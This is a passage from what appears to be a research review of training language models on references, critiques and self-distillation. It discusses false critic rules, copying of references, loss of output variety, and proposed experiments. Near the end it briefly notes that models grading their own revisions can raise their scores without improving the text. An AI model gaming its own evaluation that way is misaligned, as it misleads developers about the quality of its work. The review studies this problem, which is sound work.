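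One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles worked well because of an incorrect critique. The task in these puzzles is to work out whether various people are telling the truth, and sometimes the correct answer is "unknown". The critic wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite answer for everyone, which led to a new rule in the prompt that these puzzles always have definite answers. The rule was false, but it raised the score because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

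The same thing could happen with news summaries. If a critic complains that the pool summary omits the cost, the reviser can add the £2 million figure. But if the complaint becomes a rule that every summary must give a cost, the model may invent one when an article doesn't mention it. A false or overly broad complaint does more harm in a prompt because it affects every later text, so it is worth reading each new rule and testing the prompt on texts that weren't used to write it, including some to which the rule should not apply.

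### Copying, lost variety and learned mistakes

The most obvious risk of training with a reference is that the model learns to copy it. Kara and Ersoy showed that a reference can push a model toward its wording even where the model is already right, but they did not measure how much of that wording the trained model reproduced. Shi and colleagues' method could also lead to copying, because the model first learns to imitate the references and then judges its answers partly by how closely they match them. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores would not reveal copying. A developer could check for it by giving the model instructions that were not used in training and counting the phrases its answers share with the references before and after training. This check matters most when the reference is a style sample, because the model should imitate the style without reusing the phrases.

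Researchers have measured a loss of variety, though mainly in mathematics. In one experiment that Robert and Qader describe, self-distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became better at its usual approach and lost some unusual ones that also worked. The extra information was a correct answer chosen from the model's own attempts. Such answers usually follow its most common approach, so training makes that approach even more common.

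*DOPD* (2026) reports a similar problem. When only the version of the model providing the training signal had the extra information, results improved at first, but later they got worse and the model's output became less varied. Robert and Qader also describe evidence that a model is less likely to write words such as "wait" or "maybe", which often begin a useful check, when it already has the answer. In one study, training on such a signal lowered scores by up to 17% for models that reason at length.

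A critique may do less harm than a full solution, because it leaves correct steps alone and can encourage the model to correct itself. Robert and Qader rank feedback on errors among the safest kinds of information, but warn that the evidence for their ranking is incomplete. In Kara and Ersoy's test of three trained models, the one trained on critiques solved the largest share of problems at least once in 12 attempts, which is mildly reassuring. But the test compared these models only with one another, so it can't show whether training reduced the variety of the model's output.

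Using a critic to revise stories could make them more alike. Stahl and colleagues warn that a critic trained on a few people's ratings might discourage dialect and unusual styles, but they did not measure this. Researchers could test it by having several writers revise different stories with the critic's help, then checking whether the stories became more similar.

The evidence that models learn a critic's mistakes is stronger. The false rule in the logic-puzzle prompt and the priority scores of the story critic are both measured examples, and models that grade their own revisions can also raise their scores without improving the text. But none of these training experiments varied the share of false complaints, so developers who train on critiques have no good estimate of how accurate a critic needs to be. Researchers could get one by training copies of one model on the same critiques, with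 0%, 10% and 30% of the correct complaints replaced by false ones, and comparing the results.
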